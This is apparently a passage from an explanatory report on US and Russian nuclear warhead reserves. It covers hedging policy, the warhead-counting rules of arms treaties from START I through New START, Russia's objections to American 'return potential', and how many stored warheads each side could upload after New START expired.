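The inactive reserve guards against a fault that NNSA might introduce while refurbishing old warheads. Warheads in the inactive reserve receive no upgrades, so such a fault would not affect them. However, they would need the most work before returning to service, and some of their parts might have aged badly by then.

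### What has gone wrong so far?

There is little public evidence that the reserve has been used to replace a failed warhead type. Gates and Bodman base much of their case on technical risk. They mention serious problems during the Cold War but do not name a warhead or give a failure rate. Boyd could not determine how long a typical repair takes because most cases were still classified.

The best documented case is the original W76 warheads in managed retirement. The United States kept them in case the refurbished W76s developed a fault, and GAO did not describe any failure that made them necessary.

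Officials worry more about future problems with the warheads than about any fault they have disclosed. Each refurbishment moves a warhead slightly further from the design that engineers tested underground, and by 2008 the laboratory directors doubted they could vouch for the old types indefinitely without new tests. Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman still judged the stockpile safe and reliable.

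Repairs are also slow. Scheber quotes George Miller, a former laboratory director, who said that the refurbishments completed so far were modest in complexity but took a very long time and often ran into significant difficulties. If a fault disabled a whole type of warhead, that type could be out of service for years, and the United States would have to rely on its reserve in the meantime.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping some reserve, but it does little to establish how large the reserve should be. The Nuclear Notebook estimates that the reserve is slightly larger than the deployed force, although its figure includes logistics spares and test samples. Without a published rate of serious faults, outsiders cannot tell whether a reserve of that size is prudent or excessive.

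### From hedge to possible build-up

Hedging gained its highest official standing in 2018, when the first Trump administration listed it as one of four roles for nuclear weapons, alongside deterring attack, assuring allies and achieving American objectives if deterrence failed. The administration also told planners to take deliberate account of geopolitical dangers, which the 2013 approach had not required. In his analysis of how to carry this out, Miles treats the failure of a warhead type and a Russian breakout from New START as two of the likelier challenges. He wants the force to be able to withstand some combinations of such challenges, which are the circumstances in which a shared reserve runs short.

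Some of the policy's supporters think the reserve is useful even if nobody uses it. Soofer and Costlow (2022) argue in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* that the ability to add warheads can itself deter a rival. On this view, a rival should know about the reserve and the room for more warheads on American missiles, so keeping either secret would partly defeat the purpose.

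The Biden administration's 2022 posture review removed hedging from the list of roles for nuclear weapons. The Washington Times reported that analysts thought the change could lead to the elimination of hundreds of stored weapons, and a former Pentagon official feared that most inactive warheads would no longer be refurbished. Kristensen dismissed the edit as "cleaning up language". The size of the stockpile supports his view, since it stood at 3,750 warheads in 2020 and was almost exactly the same three years later. The review also directed NNSA to draw up a new risk management strategy with the Pentagon, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Biden posture review stays course for NNSA* (2022), so hedging continued under a different name.

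John Maurer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Washington Times that hedging had mostly been a polite way of describing preparations for Russia or China to become adversaries again, and that by 2022 they had. He still wanted to keep the warheads, both for deterrence and for bargaining over arms control. If he is right, the situation that the United States kept its geopolitical hedge for has already arrived, and the open question is whether to deploy those warheads.

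In his 2024 nuclear employment guidance, Biden told the Pentagon to keep evaluating whether the force needed adjusting, according to *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* (Liang, 2026), but he left the decision to his successor. The second Trump administration chose to begin a narrower "nuclear strategy review" rather than a full posture review. Robert Kadlec, the assistant defense secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told Congress in March 2026 that the review would examine the number of weapons needed to deter Russia and China together. In his written statement, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), he said this did not mean matching their combined arsenals "warhead for warhead".

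The review was still unfinished in September 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, previewed it in August, focusing on short-range weapons for regional wars. Neither he nor the head of Strategic Command said directly whether the deployed strategic force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Colby also described a re-examination of the employment guidance, which could change the hedging rules.

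Whether the United States needs more deployed warheads depends largely on whether the administration keeps "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. Under that requirement, every new Chinese missile silo is a reason to deploy more American warheads. Colby reportedly wants to emphasize it less. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that dropping it altogether would leave no plausible reason to enlarge the American force in response to growth in the Chinese or Russian arsenals.

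Congress has paid for the Navy to reopen missile tubes on its submarines, which would make room to deploy more of the stored warheads, and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on the Minuteman III. In *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, a late October commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Balzer (2026) argued that the administration would be right to start loading stored warheads.

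## What did arms treaties up to 2002 do with the warheads they removed?

No arms treaty that Washington and Moscow signed through 2002 required either country to destroy a nuclear warhead. The strategic treaties of the 1990s had detailed rules for destroying silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers, but each country could store, reuse or dismantle the warheads removed from them. In 1997 the two presidents agreed that the next treaty should cover warheads too, but their successors dropped the idea.

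| Treaty | Warhead limit per side | Launchers and bombers | Removed warheads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 6,000 | Limited; destruction or conversion rules | No rule | In force 1994–2009 |
| START II (1993) | 3,000–3,500 | Ban on ICBMs with several warheads | No rule | Never in force |
| START III (outlined 1997) | 2,000–2,500 | Left to negotiators | Destruction proposed | Never concluded |
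| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700–2,200 | No rule | No rule | In force 2003–2011 |

### Why negotiators counted launchers

Launchers are easier to count than warheads, partly because they are visible to satellites. Even an inspector beside an open missile may learn little about the warheads on it. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a study for the Congressional Research Service, describes the shield that the US Navy put over the warheads of its Trident missiles during inspections. The shield had a space for each of the eight warheads the rules allowed, so an inspector could confirm that the missile carried no more than eight, but not whether it carried fewer.

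There was also a military reason. A state that destroys its surplus launchers gains much less from keeping the warheads if its remaining missiles already carry as many as they can.

Under START I's counting rules, a "warhead" was "not a physical object, but a unit of account", according to the official American commentary reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. Negotiators assigned a number to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many warheads, regardless of how many it carried. The rules also undercounted some bombers. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles usually counted as 10 warheads, though it could carry up to 20.

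A new missile type counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had tested on it in flight. A state could have cheated by testing a large missile with only one or two warheads, so the negotiators added a minimum based on the weight the missile could lift. The minimum was 40 percent of that weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on the missile, rounded down. A missile that could lift 1,100 kilograms and was tested with 100-kilogram warheads would count as carrying at least four (440 ÷ 100 = 4.4).

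To remove a missile's warheads from the treaty count, a state generally had to destroy its launcher. It blew up or excavated the silo, or removed the launch tubes from the submarine. It could eliminate a bomber by cutting off the wings and tail.

### Downloading under START I

The exception was downloading, in which a state took some warheads off a type of missile, kept the missile and had the lower number counted. The treaty's text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, let each side reduce its count this way by up to 1,250 warheads at any one time. The United States could download the Minuteman III ICBM and two other existing types. The Soviet Union had already downloaded the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and could download two more types. From its two additional types, each side could remove at most 500 warheads in total and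 four from any one missile.

If the United States had cut 500 Minuteman III missiles from three warheads to one each, it would have used 1,000 of its 1,250 permitted warhead removals, leaving only 250 for its other missiles.

The treaty also covered the platform at the front of the missile, on which the warheads sit. If the United States removed any warheads from a Minuteman III, it had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one. For other types of missile, this rule applied only if the missile lost more than two warheads. A missile that went from eight warheads to six could therefore keep its old platform, with two empty places. One that went from eight to five needed a new platform, presumably with fewer places, so its owner would have had to make a larger platform before reloading it fully.

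Other rules discouraged downloading or made violations easier to spot. All ICBMs of one type at a base had to have the same assigned number of warheads. If a state downloaded a missile type other than the two named ones, it could not later deploy a new missile of the same class (land-based or submarine-based) with more warheads than the downloaded type.

The platform rule was weaker than it looks because, according to the American commentary, the negotiators never defined a platform, each side could decide what to destroy, and nobody verified the destruction. The Soviet Union said in 1990 that it had cut the SS-N-18 from seven warheads to three and destroyed all the old front ends. As evidence, the commentary cites a letter from the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. START I made reloading a clear violation and probably slowed it down, but each side largely had to trust that the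 other had destroyed its old platforms.

### START II and the plan to destroy warheads

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993. It would have banned ICBMs with more than one warhead, which are attractive targets because one or two attacking warheads can destroy many. Russia would have had to eliminate all its SS-18s but could have kept 105 SS-19s, each with one warhead instead of six.

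The United States planned to achieve much of its reduction by downloading missiles. According to Woolf, the planned force included 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and 336 Tridents with five each. Fully loaded, a Minuteman III carried three warheads and a Trident eight, so the plan meant removing 1,000 warheads from the Minutemen and 1,008 from the Tridents, far more than START I allowed. Russia's SS-19s would have lost five warheads each, one more than the old maximum.

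Article III of START II therefore loosened the rules. It lifted the caps of 1,250 and 500, allowed each side to remove five warheads from each of up to 105 ICBMs of one type, and did not require either side to destroy old platforms. The treaty required deeper cuts than START I but would have made many of them easier to reverse, especially on the American side.

Yeltsin and Bill Clinton tried to correct this in a joint statement at Helsinki in March 1997. They outlined a START III with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007. It was to include measures to make warhead stocks transparent and to destroy warheads, with the stated aim of making deep reductions irreversible and preventing a rapid increase in numbers. This was a major change from counting launchers. But the presidents did not specify how many warheads each side would destroy, so START III could still have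 allowed a reserve.

The United States and Russia had agreed to begin negotiating once START II entered into force, but it never did. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000, on condition that the United States first approve several agreements connected with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The US Senate never voted on them. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and Russia then declared that START II no longer bound it.

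Verification was another obstacle. The Clinton administration proposed a protocol on warheads in the late 1990s, but the two countries could not agree on how to check it. The American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller recalled this in 2009, in remarks cited that year by the nonproliferation researcher Nikita Perfilyev. START III might therefore have failed to cover warheads even if START II had entered into force.

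### How Russia lost the argument over destruction

When talks on a new treaty began in January 2002, Russia wanted both sides to eliminate the delivery vehicles and warheads they removed from service. The Bush administration had just completed its posture review and planned to store many of its warheads. It pointed out that neither START I nor START II had required warheads to be destroyed.

In March Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, conceded that the two sides could store warheads for a time. Russia then tried to reach the same goal through the counting rules. It proposed counting every missile as carrying its maximum number of warheads, even if some had been removed. A state could then have met the limit only by destroying missiles, and it would have had no spare missiles to carry its stored warheads. The United States refused because it wanted to be able to redeploy warheads at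 short notice. Russia gave in around the beginning of May.

The dispute extended to the treaty's title. Woolf reports that the American side apparently avoided the word "arms" because it might imply that weapons had to be eliminated. The English title refers to "strategic offensive reductions", while the Russian title refers to reducing "potentials".

### The Moscow Treaty, article by article

Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the treaty on 24 May 2002. It has five articles and fewer than 500 words, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*.

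Article I sets the only limit, which required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 "strategic nuclear warheads" by 31 December 2012. The article does not define the term but refers to earlier statements by the two presidents, so each country could count in its own way. Each could also choose its own mix of forces. Because there were no interim targets, either side could have increased its forces before the deadline, as long as it stayed within START I.

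The United States counted only "operationally deployed" warheads. The administration's *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), sent to the Senate and reprinted by the Arms Control Association, defined these as warheads on ICBMs in their launchers, warheads on missiles aboard submarines, and weapons loaded on heavy bombers or stored at their bases. A few spares at bomber bases did not count.

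This rule was fairly strict for bombers, since it included actual weapons stored nearby, but very lenient for missiles. A warhead stopped counting as soon as crews took it off its missile, even if it went into a bunker and its place on the missile stayed open. Two Trident submarines would be in overhaul at any time, and their missiles counted as carrying no warheads. Woolf calculates that the United States would have kept nearly 4,000 warheads under the treaty if the rule had counted every warhead its forces could carry.

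The two methods came to produce very different totals. In July 2009, American forces still counted as 5,916 warheads under START I, partly because the United States had emptied silos and converted submarines without destroying the launchers. Yet NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty* reports that the country had already reached 2,200 operationally deployed warheads that February. Much of the apparent difference between a limit of 6,000 and one of 2,200 therefore came from the counting rules.

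Article II of the new treaty notes that START I remained in force. The new treaty had no verification of its own, so both sides relied on START I's inspections and data exchanges. These were designed to check a different count and were due to end in December 2009, three years before the new treaty's deadline. Woolf cites press reports suggesting that American intelligence thought Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads over the limit without detection.

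Article III set up a commission that was to meet twice a year. General Yuri Baluyevsky, a senior Russian officer, said after the signing that the commission could discuss stored warheads, but it never did.

Under Article IV, either side could withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. START I had required six months' notice and a claim that extraordinary events had endangered the country's supreme interests. The United States had proposed a notice period of 45 days and a right to exceed the limit temporarily. Article IV also set the treaty to expire on 31 December 2012, the day the limit took effect, unless the two countries extended it.

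### Was storage good enough?

Secretary of State Colin Powell made the administration's case in July 2002, at the first hearing published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002). He said the United States had chosen its number of warheads to meet its own needs and would have reduced its forces whatever Russia did. The treaty left both countries free to respond to events, which he thought suited a relationship that was no longer hostile.

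Powell said that no earlier treaty had eliminated stored warheads and that accounting for them was extremely complex. He expected both countries to destroy many of them anyway, because storage costs money, but to keep replacements, samples for testing and "some little hedge in case something goes wrong".

Joseph Biden, the committee's chairman, supported the treaty but asked how binding it could be when its limit took effect on the day it expired. Richard Lugar, a senior Republican, acknowledged that critics wanted warheads dismantled, but replied that a treaty that tried to solve every problem would have failed. He was comfortable with the United States storing warheads and liked the flexibility this gave. He worried that Russian warheads might fall into the wrong hands, and he wanted Congress to keep paying to secure them.

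Critics in both countries thought the treaty should have required each side to destroy warheads or missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, lists "non-permanent reductions" among the treaty's weaknesses, since the removed warheads could go into storage and later return to service. Some Russians argued that the treaty was also unequal, because Russia would have to scrap aging missiles for lack of money while the United States could keep both its spare warheads and the missiles to carry them.

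Powell was right about the precedents, but they don't fully resolve the critics' concern. START I could leave removed warheads unregulated at less risk because it limited the number of empty places on missiles and penalized states for creating them. The Moscow Treaty had no such rule, so once START I expired, it would have let either side keep as many empty places as it liked.

Few legislators wanted to reject the treaty over this. The Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003, after defeating two amendments, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. One would have required the Senate's approval for withdrawal and failed by 50 to 44. The other would have required annual reports on compliance and failed by 50 to 45. Russia's lower house approved the treaty in May, after delaying its vote because of the American invasion of Iraq. Most Russian legislators who commented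 praised Putin for obtaining a binding treaty, since Bush had initially thought a handshake would be enough.

Other NPT members had reason to be less pleased with the Moscow Treaty. In 2000 they had agreed with the United States and Russia to apply irreversibility to arms reductions. Step 7 of the same plan called for START II to enter into force, START III to be concluded and the ABM Treaty to be preserved, but by the summer of 2002 none of these could be achieved. The Moscow Treaty's preamble cites Article VI of the NPT but does not mention irreversibility. The Non-Aligned members noted the treaty and objected to cuts in deployment alone, as they would again in 2015. Perfilyev likewise concludes that the treaty went against the principle adopted in 2000 because it did not provide for dismantling warheads.

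### Where the warheads went

The Moscow Treaty probably had little effect on the size of the American force. Bush had announced the same numbers six months before signing it, and Powell told senators that the United States was going to make these cuts anyway. The limit never became binding, because New START replaced the treaty on 5 February 2011, almost two years before the deadline, under a clause in the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

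The United States also made a much larger cut that no treaty required. Its stockpile fell from 10,027 warheads in September 2003 to 4,881 in September 2012, according to figures the government later declassified. Most of this cut followed from Bush's 2004 decision to shrink the stockpile by 2012. The Pentagon reached his target in 2007, five years early, and he then ordered a further cut of about 15 percent. The Moscow Treaty would have allowed him to keep all of these warheads in storage.

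This partly confirms Powell's prediction that the United States would get rid of warheads it did not need. But even with 2,200 strategic warheads deployed, more than half the 2012 stockpile would have been reserves, spares and short-range weapons. Also, the warheads that left the stockpile were not all dismantled immediately.

What happened to the removed warheads varied by type. The W62, an old Minuteman warhead, and the W87, from the ten-warhead Peacekeeper ICBM, left their original missiles in the same period of reductions. NNSA finished dismantling the W62 in 2010. After the Air Force retired the Peacekeeper in 2005, some W87s replaced older warheads on Minuteman IIIs, and the W87 is still deployed.

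Russia's deployed force was also shrinking, mainly because its missiles were wearing out faster than it could afford to replace them. Woolf estimated that the force could fall to about 1,600 warheads if Russia built ten single-warhead missiles a year, or stay near 2,060 if it built thirty a year with three warheads each. START II would have forbidden the second option. According to NTI, outside experts put the force at nearly 2,600 warheads in January 2010. Russia published no count under the treaty and did not have to disclose what it did with the warheads it removed.

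## Why does Russia object to the American reserve, and what reserve does it keep?

In 2002 Russia failed to get the United States to destroy the warheads it was removing, or the missiles that had carried them, and it has complained ever since. Russian officials call the problem *vozvratny potentsial*, or return potential, meaning the ability to put removed warheads back on their delivery vehicles. This ability depends on stored warheads, empty places for them, and any converted bombers and launch tubes that could be converted back. Russia has its own insurance, but it relies less on spare strategic warheads than the United States does.

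### The complaint in the 1990s

The United States' ability to return stored warheads to its missiles was already a source of objection when the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, debated START II. According to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma*, most of Russia's multiple-warhead ICBMs carried ten warheads, and the treaty did not let Russia keep them with one, so it would have had to scrap them. The American Minuteman III carried only three, so the United States could remove two and keep the missile. In April 1998 two opponents of ratification, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, warned that the United States could hold 2,000 warheads in storage, ready to go back on its missiles. Their figure was realistic, since the United States was planning to take 2,008 warheads off its missiles.

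Many supporters of START II agreed that it favored the United States. Alexei Arbatov and Petr Romashkin wanted to ratify it anyway and correct the imbalance in START III, possibly by requiring both sides to destroy the warheads they removed. Opponents replied that the United States would have little reason to negotiate START III once it had such an advantage.

*Процесс сокращения ядерных вооружений и контроль над ними в российско-американских отношениях* (Дьяков, Мясников and Соков, 2006), a study from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, traces the problem of return potential to the American negotiating position that treaties should limit only delivery vehicles that actually carried nuclear weapons. This left the others free to return to nuclear service. The study calls return potential one of the main issues in the START II debate and the START III talks, and argues that the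 Moscow Treaty made the problem worse.

### "Warheads do not fly on their own"

Russia had more success in the New START negotiations of 2009 and 2010. Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, reconstructs them partly from leaked American diplomatic cables. Anatoly Antonov, who headed the Russian delegation, liked to say that "warheads do not fly on their own". He therefore wanted to limit launchers, including empty ones.

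The Russians worried most about the Trident submarines. The United States had 14, each with 24 launch tubes, and each missile could carry eight warheads, so the fleet had room for 2,688. Russian military experts estimated that the Navy could load more than 2,000 warheads. They were less concerned about unused ICBM silos.

| Limit | Russia's opening position | American opening position | New START |
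|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,675 | 1,500 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 500 | 1,100 | 700 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers | 600 | 850 | 800 |

Russia's figures would have allowed an average of 3.4 warheads for each deployed missile or bomber, and the American figures 1.4. The final limits allow an average of 2.2. With fewer missiles, each side would have had to load them more fully to reach its warhead limit, leaving less room to add warheads from storage. Antonov had told his American counterpart, Rose Gottemoeller, that accepting even 700 launchers would be a serious concession, but Russia settled for 800.

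The United States at first opposed any limit on empty launchers. Gottemoeller argued that reloading was slow and that Russian satellites would detect it. Her delegation offered instead to declare how many spare warheads it stored at operational bomber bases, limit their number, and work out inspections. It also wanted to count the weapons available for bombers and verify the numbers at storage sites. Russia declined, citing technical difficulties and cost. It gave up a chance to inspect part of the American reserve but avoided opening its own storage sites.

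### The converted bombers and launch tubes

New START let a state exclude a launcher or bomber from its count by converting it so that it could no longer perform its nuclear role. The United States converted 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each submarine, and 41 B-52H bombers under this rule. The Navy removed equipment that ejects a missile from its tube. The Air Force removed equipment that a B-52 crew needs to arm nuclear weapons, and kept the aircraft for conventional missions.

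Russia thought that technicians could reinstall what they had removed from American delivery vehicles converted under New START. In August 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia could not verify that the conversions were irreversible, according to Interfax's *U.S. may rearm some strategic delivery vehicles reequipped under New START* (2018). He said that in the worst case, the United States could quickly put up to 2,000 warheads back on these vehicles.

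That number looks too high. Eight warheads for each of the 56 tubes and 20 cruise missiles for each of the 41 bombers add up to 1,268. The Navy would also need an extra Trident missile for every tube it restored.

The United States replied that its conversions complied with the treaty, because the tubes could not launch missiles and the bombers could not use nuclear weapons. Both governments could be right, since a launcher may be unusable today and still be repairable. They disagreed about whether the treaty allowed launchers to remain repairable.

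The two countries had faced a similar problem under START I, when the United States wanted to convert two older missile submarines for special operations without removing their launch tubes. It agreed to open the tubes in port for at least 12 hours, up to twice a year, if Russia asked to check that they were empty. When the Navy began converting four Trident submarines in the same way, Russia proposed a similar arrangement. Дьяков and colleagues reported in 2006 that the United States had not answered. Such checks would have shown whether a tube held a missile, but not how quickly the Navy could make a disabled tube work again.

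### Did return potential end New START?

In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on Washington's wish to use its return potential. He said the Americans had confirmed they were ready to use it and to re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to *Гатилов* (2026) in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета. If he meant the converted B-52s, Russia was right that the United States could reverse those conversions. In Sputnik's English version of the interview, *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), he also repeated his older complaint that Washington had unlawfully excluded several dozen delivery platforms from the treaty.

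Gatilov's statement omits much of why the treaty ended. New START allowed only one extension, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and halted inspections and data exchanges. Moscow later offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired without an American reply. President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, according to the Associated Press (2026).

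Gatilov acknowledged that Washington was not yet officially talking about increasing its number of warheads. The reserve gave the United States a reason to value its freedom from limits, but there is little public evidence that this reason was decisive.

### Does the old imbalance still exist?

Russia's complaint had a real basis in the 1990s and 2000s, when the United States mostly took warheads off missiles that it kept, while Russia's missiles were wearing out. Дьяков and colleagues expected Russia's warhead numbers to depend on aging Soviet ICBMs until between 2015 and 2020. They feared that the numbers would then collapse, making it impossible to keep up Russia's image as an equal partner.

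They also described how Russia could avoid this. It could put several warheads on its new Topol-M missile, though START I prohibited this. One of its submarine missiles counted as carrying four warheads under START I, but engineers had worked on a version with ten. So Russia was considering how to add warheads to its own missiles while objecting to America's ability to do so.

After START I expired in 2009, Russia deployed the three-warhead Yars, which its engineers developed from the single-warhead Topol-M. In the last New START data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States declared 1,420 on 659. Russia's average of 2.9 warheads per missile or bomber, against 2.2 for the United States, suggests that American missiles had more room for additional warheads, though Russian missiles clearly had some too. *Nuclear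 Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists report, warns that both countries could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and that their deployed forces could double within a few years.

The imbalance is now mainly in the number of spare strategic warheads. The Nuclear Notebook estimates that Russia has less than half as many as the United States. Moscow can still object that the American reserve is larger, but it can no longer say that only the United States has return potential.

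### Russia's own insurance

Most of Russia's reserve, about 1,800 warheads, is non-strategic. Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, explains that Russia came to see these warheads as a way to offset NATO's superiority in conventional forces, and that Putin has no intention of giving them up. The warheads would not fill empty places on ICBMs, so they are not a hedge in the American sense.

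The United States has long wanted a treaty to cover nonstrategic nuclear weapons. In 2006 Russia refused to discuss them until Washington withdrew its own nuclear bombs from Europe, while the United States refused to discuss its sea-launched cruise missiles. Дьяков (2022), in *Перспективы ограничения нестратегического ядерного оружия*, found the two sides still far from agreement.

Russia's warhead factories give it another form of insurance. Western analysts generally think that Russia continued to make and rebuild warheads after the Cold War, but nobody outside the Russian government has a reliable figure for the output. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, the state corporation that runs the plants, said in September 2026 that the nuclear weapons complex had moved far ahead, according to РИА Новости's *Ядерно-оружейный комплекс России шагнул далеко вперед, заявил Лихачев* (2026). His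 statement doesn't indicate how many warheads the plants produce.

Because Russia has working factories, it has probably never depended on spare warheads as heavily as the United States does. A treaty that banned reserve warheads but ignored factories would therefore hurt the United States more than Russia. This makes Moscow's focus on stored warheads look somewhat selective.

### What outsiders know about the Russian stocks

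Russia does not say how many warheads it keeps at each storage site, so analysts rely on indirect evidence. When Russia was preparing to station nuclear weapons in Belarus, the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Nuclear Weapons Deployment Plans in Belarus* used satellite images to identify a possible storage site near Asipovichy. The images showed workers building a double-fenced security perimeter at a weapons depot, soon after a Russian defense official reportedly inspected the area. Such a perimeter can suggest that a site is meant for warheads, but it cannot show whether any are there.

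American officials also complain about deployed warheads. In a report on 2024, the State Department said that Russia might have exceeded New START's limit by a small number during parts of that year (Devyatkin, 2026, *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*). The department later said that Russia had probably exceeded the treaty's limits more than once (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

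The institute, which favors a larger American arsenal, adds that Russia may have thousands more nuclear weapons than most Western estimates suggest. It notes that American inspectors have not visited Russian bases since March 2020, an absence that would have made it easier for Russia to load extra warheads unnoticed. The lack of inspections makes the estimates less certain, but it is not evidence of thousands of hidden weapons. US Strategic Command's estimate is only about 200 warheads higher than the Notebook's.

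### Security concern or bargaining position?

Russia's objection began as a serious security concern. Starchak describes a fear in Moscow that the United States could destroy much of the Russian arsenal in a first strike with precise conventional weapons, then use missile defenses to intercept whatever Russia launched in reply. Extra American warheads would make such a strike more dangerous. In 1998 Yuri Maslyukov, a Communist politician, warned that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010. Against a force that small, 2,000 American warheads in storage would have mattered a great deal. Russian legislators could not have known that the forecast would prove far too low.

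The complaint also seems to have been sincere. Russian negotiators raised it under Yeltsin, Putin and Medvedev, and in 2009 they proposed launcher limits that would have bound Russia too. Russia would have given up less than the United States under those limits, however, because its missile force was already shrinking.

In recent years the objection has looked more like a bargaining position. Ryabkov said in January 2026 that Russia's security would not suffer if New START lapsed, because the country's own capabilities guaranteed it "100%". His confidence is weak evidence, since officials rarely admit to feeling vulnerable, but it fits Starchak's view that the Kremlin treats arms talks mainly as a way to win American concessions. Starchak argues that Putin's offer of another year under the limits would have preserved what Moscow considers its advantage in new weapons while preventing an American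 build-up.

Russia's attitude to verification is the strongest evidence that it wants to limit American options more than it wants to limit reserves in general. In 2002 it asked that both sides destroy the warheads they removed, but Дьяков and colleagues report that broad monitoring of warheads, including their dismantlement, never found support in Russia. Without such monitoring, neither country could be sure that the other had destroyed its warheads.

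## How many warheads could each side put back now that New START has ended?

In theory, the United States could roughly double the strategic warheads it has on missiles and at bomber bases, from about 1,670 to 3,500. Russia could add between 800 and 1,100 to its 1,800. New START's expiry in February 2026 removed the legal barrier to both build-ups, but no public evidence shows that either has begun. Neither country could reach its maximum quickly, because reloading a whole force of land-based missiles takes years, although weapons can reach a bomber base in weeks.

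### What New START limited

New START set three ceilings for each side: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Under Article III of the treaty, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, each side counted the reentry vehicles actually in place on its missiles. Each reentry vehicle is a shell that protects one warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. A Trident with four warheads therefore counted as four, rather than as the fixed number that START I assigned to its type. Inspectors could visit bases to check the counts. Before Russia suspended the treaty, the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

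New START's rule for bombers was much looser. It counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles, so the United States could have moved hundreds of weapons to its bomber bases without breaking the treaty.

New START did not count warheads in storage. Its ceiling of 800 launchers restrained their use indirectly by limiting how many empty launchers a state could keep, but it did not limit empty places on deployed missiles, where there is the most room for more warheads.

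The last official American breakdown, for September 2022, appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The United States had 396 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, 220 Tridents with 981 warheads between them, and 43 bombers, each counted as one warhead. The total was 1,420 warheads, 130 below the treaty limit.

### What the United States could load

Knox gives the fullest public calculation of how many warheads could be put back, using the Nuclear Notebook's 2025 estimates. For each weapon, the limit is the number of places for warheads or the number of warheads available, whichever is smaller. The Notebook's 2026 edition gives the same figures for deployed American strategic warheads.

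| Weapon | Deployed | Places | Warheads available | Time to load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 820 on deployed aircraft, 1,128 on all | 780 | Weeks |
| Trident II | 970 | 2,240 | 1,920 | About six months |
| Minuteman III | 400 | About 800 | 800 | Several years |
| Total | 1,670 | | 3,500 | |

The Air Force keeps about 300 weapons at its bomber bases and could bring 480 more by truck, mostly from a large underground depot in New Mexico. The deployed bombers could carry 660 of these 780 weapons at once. The ten B-2s have room for 160 of the 280 available bombs, and the 33 B-52s have room for all 500 cruise missiles. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' February analysis of the treaty's end, warns that loading live weapons would expose them to accidents and terrorist attack.

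The submarines offer the largest increase. The fleet has 14 boats with 20 working launch tubes each, and each missile can hold eight warheads, so a fully loaded fleet could carry 2,240 warheads, more than the 1,920 available. But in 2022 only 220 of the 280 tubes held missiles. Those missiles could carry 1,760 warheads, so the Navy would have to fill more tubes to load all 1,920. The work would take months because the Navy would load each submarine when it returned to port.

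The Navy would probably load its submarine missiles well below their maximum. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot make a small strike, because even one missile delivers eight. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads more realistic than the theoretical maximum of 800 to 900.

Reopening the 56 tubes that the Navy disabled under New START would help with that problem by spreading the same number of warheads over more missiles. If all 336 tubes held missiles, 1,920 warheads would average fewer than six per missile.

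Minuteman III missiles would be the slowest to load with more warheads. About half of the 400 deployed missiles carry the W78 warhead and could each hold up to three. The rest carry a single W87 and have no room for another. Two hundred missiles with three warheads and 200 with one would carry 800 in total, which matches the estimated supply. The Air Force also keeps 50 empty silos ready for missiles, but filling them would spread the same warheads over more missiles without adding any.

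Crews at Minot Air Force Base practiced returning a Minuteman to three warheads in July 2020, and the Air Force sometimes test-fires the missile with several unarmed reentry vehicles. Doing this across the force would be harder. The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reports that at least some missiles would need a different payload bus, the part that releases each warhead on its own course. At General Blaisdell's 2002 rule of thumb of one missile a week, converting 200 would take almost four years.

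### Why published totals differ

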